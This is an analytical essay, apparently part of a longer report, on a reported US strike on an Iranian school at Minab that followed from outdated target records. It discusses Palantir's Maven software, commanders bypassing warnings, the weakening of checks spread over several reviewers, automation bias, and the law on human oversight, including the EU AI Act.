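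Outdated records are the easiest kind of corruption for a computer to detect, and the targeting system did detect them. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". According to *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of CNN's reporting, a senior officer had to approve a site with such a warning before it could go on the strike list.

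Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that analysts updated some records before the war, starting with mobile targets and those that posed a greater threat, but left fixed sites largely unverified. This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but a building can become a school without moving. Its coordinates may then stay correct for decades after its description has become false.

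### What was the software supposed to do?

Planners used the Maven Smart System, a program from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest and rank targets. There are three conflicting accounts of its role.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials blamed the strike on the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs. They said the base would have been on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that an AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

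The second account comes from officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. According to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, some military staff expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Straits Times lists over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery among the causes that investigators found.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in them, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, told the BBC that responsibility always remains with the military, according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

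All three accounts could be largely true. People may have made the original mistake and Maven may have worked as designed, while some of its users believed it was designed to do more. None of the reports shows that Maven chose the school by itself. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. The company could evidently build such a check, but that doesn't show it was obliged to provide one earlier.

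It is also not clear that more AI would make targeting safer overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate.

The Decoder explains that the military's own rules make target vetting, a formal check of the intelligence behind a target, optional. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone at Central Command requested it.

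### Why five reviewers can be worse than one

The proposed target went through reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Each of these groups had some chance to find the error, or had colleagues who did:

| Who | What they could have contributed | What reportedly happened |
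|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | A correction to the record | The note went into an unconnected tool |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Current data | It supplied outdated data |
| Reviewers at Central Command | A comparison of old and new images | They were confident in the label |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | A search for civilians near the target | The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site |
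| Senior commanders | A delay until someone had updated the record | They bypassed the warnings |

Adding reviewers can make an organisation less likely to find an error if each relies on the others. Suppose a single reviewer, knowing that nobody else will check, compares every target with fresh evidence and catches 90 per cent of false records. Now suppose five reviewers each check only one target in five this way because they expect the others to check. Each then catches 18 per cent of false records. If they choose targets independently, the chance that at least one catches a given false record is 1 − 0.82^5, or 63 per cent. To match the single reviewer, each of the five would have to check about 41 per cent of the targets.

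The approvals also mislead the last person to review the target. If four earlier reviewers had each checked thoroughly, all four would approve a school only once in 10,000 cases, so their agreement would be very strong evidence that the target was military. If each checked only one target in five, all four would approve a school 45 per cent of the time, and their agreement would be only about twice as likely for a real base as for a school. A commander who sees four signatures can't tell how much the reviewers checked.

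An organisation can fix much of this by making one named person responsible for checking the inputs and recording what they looked at. A commander can learn much more from "Compared with an image taken this month, which shows a playground" than from "Approved", because the longer entry describes the check and lets the commander judge whether it was independent of the original record.

For the school, a quick internet search might have been enough of an independent check, as Albergotti points out. Such a search works well against stale data, but an enemy who knew that American planners relied on business listings could list an imaginary school inside a real base. If manipulation is a serious possibility, planners also need evidence that is harder to forge, such as images taken over several weeks that show children arriving.

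### How speed removes the option to wait

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials Bloomberg interviewed said negotiations collapsed shortly before the war, leaving only days to assess and approve targets, which would normally have taken much longer. Even a low error rate does great harm at this scale. If 1 per cent of the records had a mistake as serious as the one at Minab, a list of 1,000 targets would include ten such sites.

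Suppose an independent check takes an analyst two hours. Checking 1,000 targets then takes 2,000 hours, or four ten-hour days for 50 analysts. Software that assembles the list in minutes doesn't shorten this work unless it also does the checking. If the organisation doesn't add analysts, checks are likely to become shorter or disappear.

Under the earlier rule for delay, a check is worth waiting for when the wait is unlikely to make the action too late. A building will normally still be there the next day, so the rule seems to favour taking the doubtful fixed sites off the first day's list. The argument for striking at once is that an opening attack depends on surprise, and that people and equipment may leave a base once the war has started. That might justify striking a headquarters or a missile store quickly, but it is a much weaker reason to strike a building whose record had been flagged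 as old.

The commanders also had more control over their timetable than a pilot who has seconds to avoid a mountain. The senators point out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

People under pressure tend to accept the default, so commanders could have protected the option to wait by deciding beforehand that an outdated record would drop off the list unless someone added new evidence. The reported system instead let a senior officer approve the site despite the warning.

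### When the recommendation becomes the default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who treats a recommendation as the default and faces an extra loss if they depart from it and turn out to be wrong. The loss might come from an audit, a reprimand or regret. It affects only the person who decides, so the organisation would prefer them to ignore it.

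In their model, the person chooses between a safe and a risky action. The risky action is better if the state of the world is good, and the safe one if it is bad. Let c1 be the loss from playing safe needlessly and c2 the loss from taking the risk when the state is bad. Without a recommendation, the earlier comparison of losses applies, and the person should play safe when the chance of a bad state is above:

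c1 / (c1 + c2)

If the system recommends the risky action, a person who needlessly plays safe suffers an extra loss, d1. If it recommends the safe action, a person who wrongly takes the risk suffers an extra loss, d2. The thresholds become:

- After a risky recommendation: (c1 + d1) / (c1 + c2 + d1)
- After a safe recommendation: c1 / (c1 + c2 + d2)

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to send a patient home. Keeping a healthy patient in hospital counts as a loss of 1, and sending a seriously ill one home counts as a loss of 9. The chance of illness shown in the table is the doctor's estimate after taking the recommendation into account.

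| Situation | Extra loss to the doctor | Doctor keeps the patient in if the chance of illness is above |
|---|---|---|
| No fear of blame | None | 10% |
| System recommends sending the patient home | 2 for needlessly keeping a patient in | 25% |
| System recommends keeping the patient in | 9 for wrongly sending a patient home | 5% |

Suppose the system recommends sending a patient home because a test result is normal, but the patient looks unwell and the doctor suspects that the result belongs to someone else. The doctor puts the chance of serious illness at 20 per cent. The hospital's expected loss is 1.8 if the patient goes home and 0.8 if they stay. But fear of blame raises the doctor's own expected loss from keeping the patient in to 2.4, so the doctor follows the advice despite doubting the test result.

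Fear of blame can eliminate the benefit of combining two sources of information. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, a person and a machine each receive a different number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the state is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Suppose either kind of mistake causes a loss of 1, and the machine recommends the safe action when its number is above one half. The table shows how often the person then makes the wrong choice. In the last row, the machine outputs "don't know" when its number is between one third and two thirds.

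| What the machine can say | No fear of blame | Extra loss of 2 | Overwhelming fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 12.5% | 15.6% | 25% |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know" | 8.3% | 9.7% | 13.9% |

When the fear is overwhelming, the person always obeys, and the two do no better together than either would alone. The "don't know" answer helps in every column, and helps more as the fear increases, because the person has no recommendation to defy when their own information matters most. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that a system should sometimes withhold its advice. In a targeting system, a record that nobody had verified for years could appear as "use unknown" instead of "military". A reviewer would then have to find evidence for the "military" label, rather than evidence against it.

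Nobody has shown that fear of blame affected the reviewers at Minab. The reports describe people who were confident in the label, not people who had doubts and kept quiet. The model may fit the commanders' response to the warnings better, since a warning is also a recommendation. If commanders face minor personal consequences for setting a warning aside and serious ones for holding up the strike list, warnings won't delay many strikes.

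### What the law requires

Under the laws of war, an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that they are not (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Amnesty International concluded that the evidence indicated the United States had failed to take "all feasible precautions". According to the Ukrainian report *Провал розвідки і технологій* (Focus.ua), the United Nations said it had sufficient grounds to consider the strike a war crime. However, the duty to verify falls on the force as a whole, which doesn't settle which of its members must compare an old record with a new image.

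The European Union's AI Act divides the work in more detail. It covers "high-risk" civilian systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess credit. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have applied at Minab, even to a European army.

Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards against one person's carelessness, but the same mislabelled photograph could still mislead both.

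Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour. Its examples of such attempts include manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't require the system to verify that each input is still true, so a program that correctly processes an outdated, ten-year-old record could arguably satisfy it.

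Article 26 of the Act partly fills this gap. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as it controls those data. A hospital that keeps its own records clearly has this duty, but one that buys records from a company could argue that it doesn't control them. Central Command was in a similar position when it relied on data from another agency.

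These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

### Does oversight put the blame on the wrong person?

Critics argue that a duty of oversight can protect everyone except the overseer. The company can say that a person approved the action, and the organisation can say that it appointed someone to check. That person may have had two minutes to decide and a screen showing the same false record that the AI used. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

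The doctor example shows why more blame may not help. The hospital could restore the doctor's threshold to 10 per cent by adding a penalty of 18 for wrongly following advice to send a patient home, which would balance the existing penalty of 2 for needlessly ignoring that advice. This would help a doctor who already suspects that the test result is false. But a doctor who believes a false result and puts the chance of illness at 2 per cent will still send the patient home. Changing that decision would take a penalty of about 138. The doctor would then keep every patient with an estimated risk slightly above 2 per cent in hospital, and nearly all of those patients would be healthy.

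The usual reply is that the Act also requires the provider to make oversight possible, and requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer who demands 500 approvals a day is therefore in a poor position to blame the person who gave them. Removing the overseer's duty would also remove someone who might notice errors that the system cannot detect, as the call workers in Allegheny County did when their tool displayed false scores.

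This reply is good if regulators enforce the duties on providers and employers as strictly as those on individuals. Regulators would need to ask what evidence the overseer could see, how long the overseer had for each decision, and what happened to colleagues who refused to approve. If the overseer saw only the system's own data, the organisation has no check on the inputs, however many people approve the result.

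Penalties are most useful when they fall on those who can obtain better evidence. A reviewer who can order a new satellite image has a reason to do so if they will be held responsible for a false record. At Minab, the people best able to improve the evidence were probably the officials who ran the unconnected databases, those who cut the civilian-harm team, and the commanders who could have waited for updated records. A supplier such as Palantir could share the duty of checking, but only if the contract states which errors its software will look for, so that customers know which ones they must find themselves.

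An organisation also has to find out what went wrong before it can assign responsibility fairly. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. They also said the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and took longer because the failures went back years and involved many layers.
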